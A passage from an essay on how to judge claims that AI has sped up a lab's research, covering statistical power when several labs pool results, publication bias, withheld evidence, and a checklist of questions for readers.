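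This assumes that the system helps every lab equally. If the speedup varies between labs, with about two-thirds of them between 1.2 and 1.8, the power falls to about 72%. Adding a seventh lab would then help more than recording more wins in the same six. The labs would also have to test similar systems, use the same threshold for a win and follow their teams for the same length of time.

Pooling works only if labs commit, before they know their results, to sharing them. If the true speedup is 1.2 and only labs with significant results report them, adding more labs will produce a very precise estimate of about 2.6. Secrecy is a less serious obstacle than it seems, because a pooled analysis doesn't require details of what anyone discovered. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers accelerate, but an outside organization could work with the number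 of wins in each group, the number of teams, the method of assignment and the dates.

### A checklist for judging a report

Someone reading a claim that AI has sped up a lab's research can ask:

- What was the comparison? If the lab compared itself with its own past, look for everything else that changed, especially hiring, computing power and training methods.
- What got faster? Coding tasks, researchers' labor, benchmark scores and the lab's overall progress can all have different speedups.
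- How many teams were there, and how many wins in each group? The number of researchers or lines of code can make a tiny study look large.
- Did the lab choose the outcome, the start date and the stopping date before seeing the data, and is there a dated plan to prove it?
- How many outcomes did it measure, and does it give the results for all of them?
- What happens to the estimate without the largest win, or without the newest model?
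- What does the interval cover? Ask for the range across other reasonable analyses as well, which may be wider.
- For a true speedup of 1.2 or 1.5, how much power did the study have, and how exaggerated would a significant estimate be?
- Does the interval include 1? Does it include the threshold that matters?
- If the report credits AI with the gain, did that come from random assignment, a calculation or somebody's judgment?
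- What evidence did the lab withhold, and has anyone independent seen it?
- Would the lab have published the opposite result?
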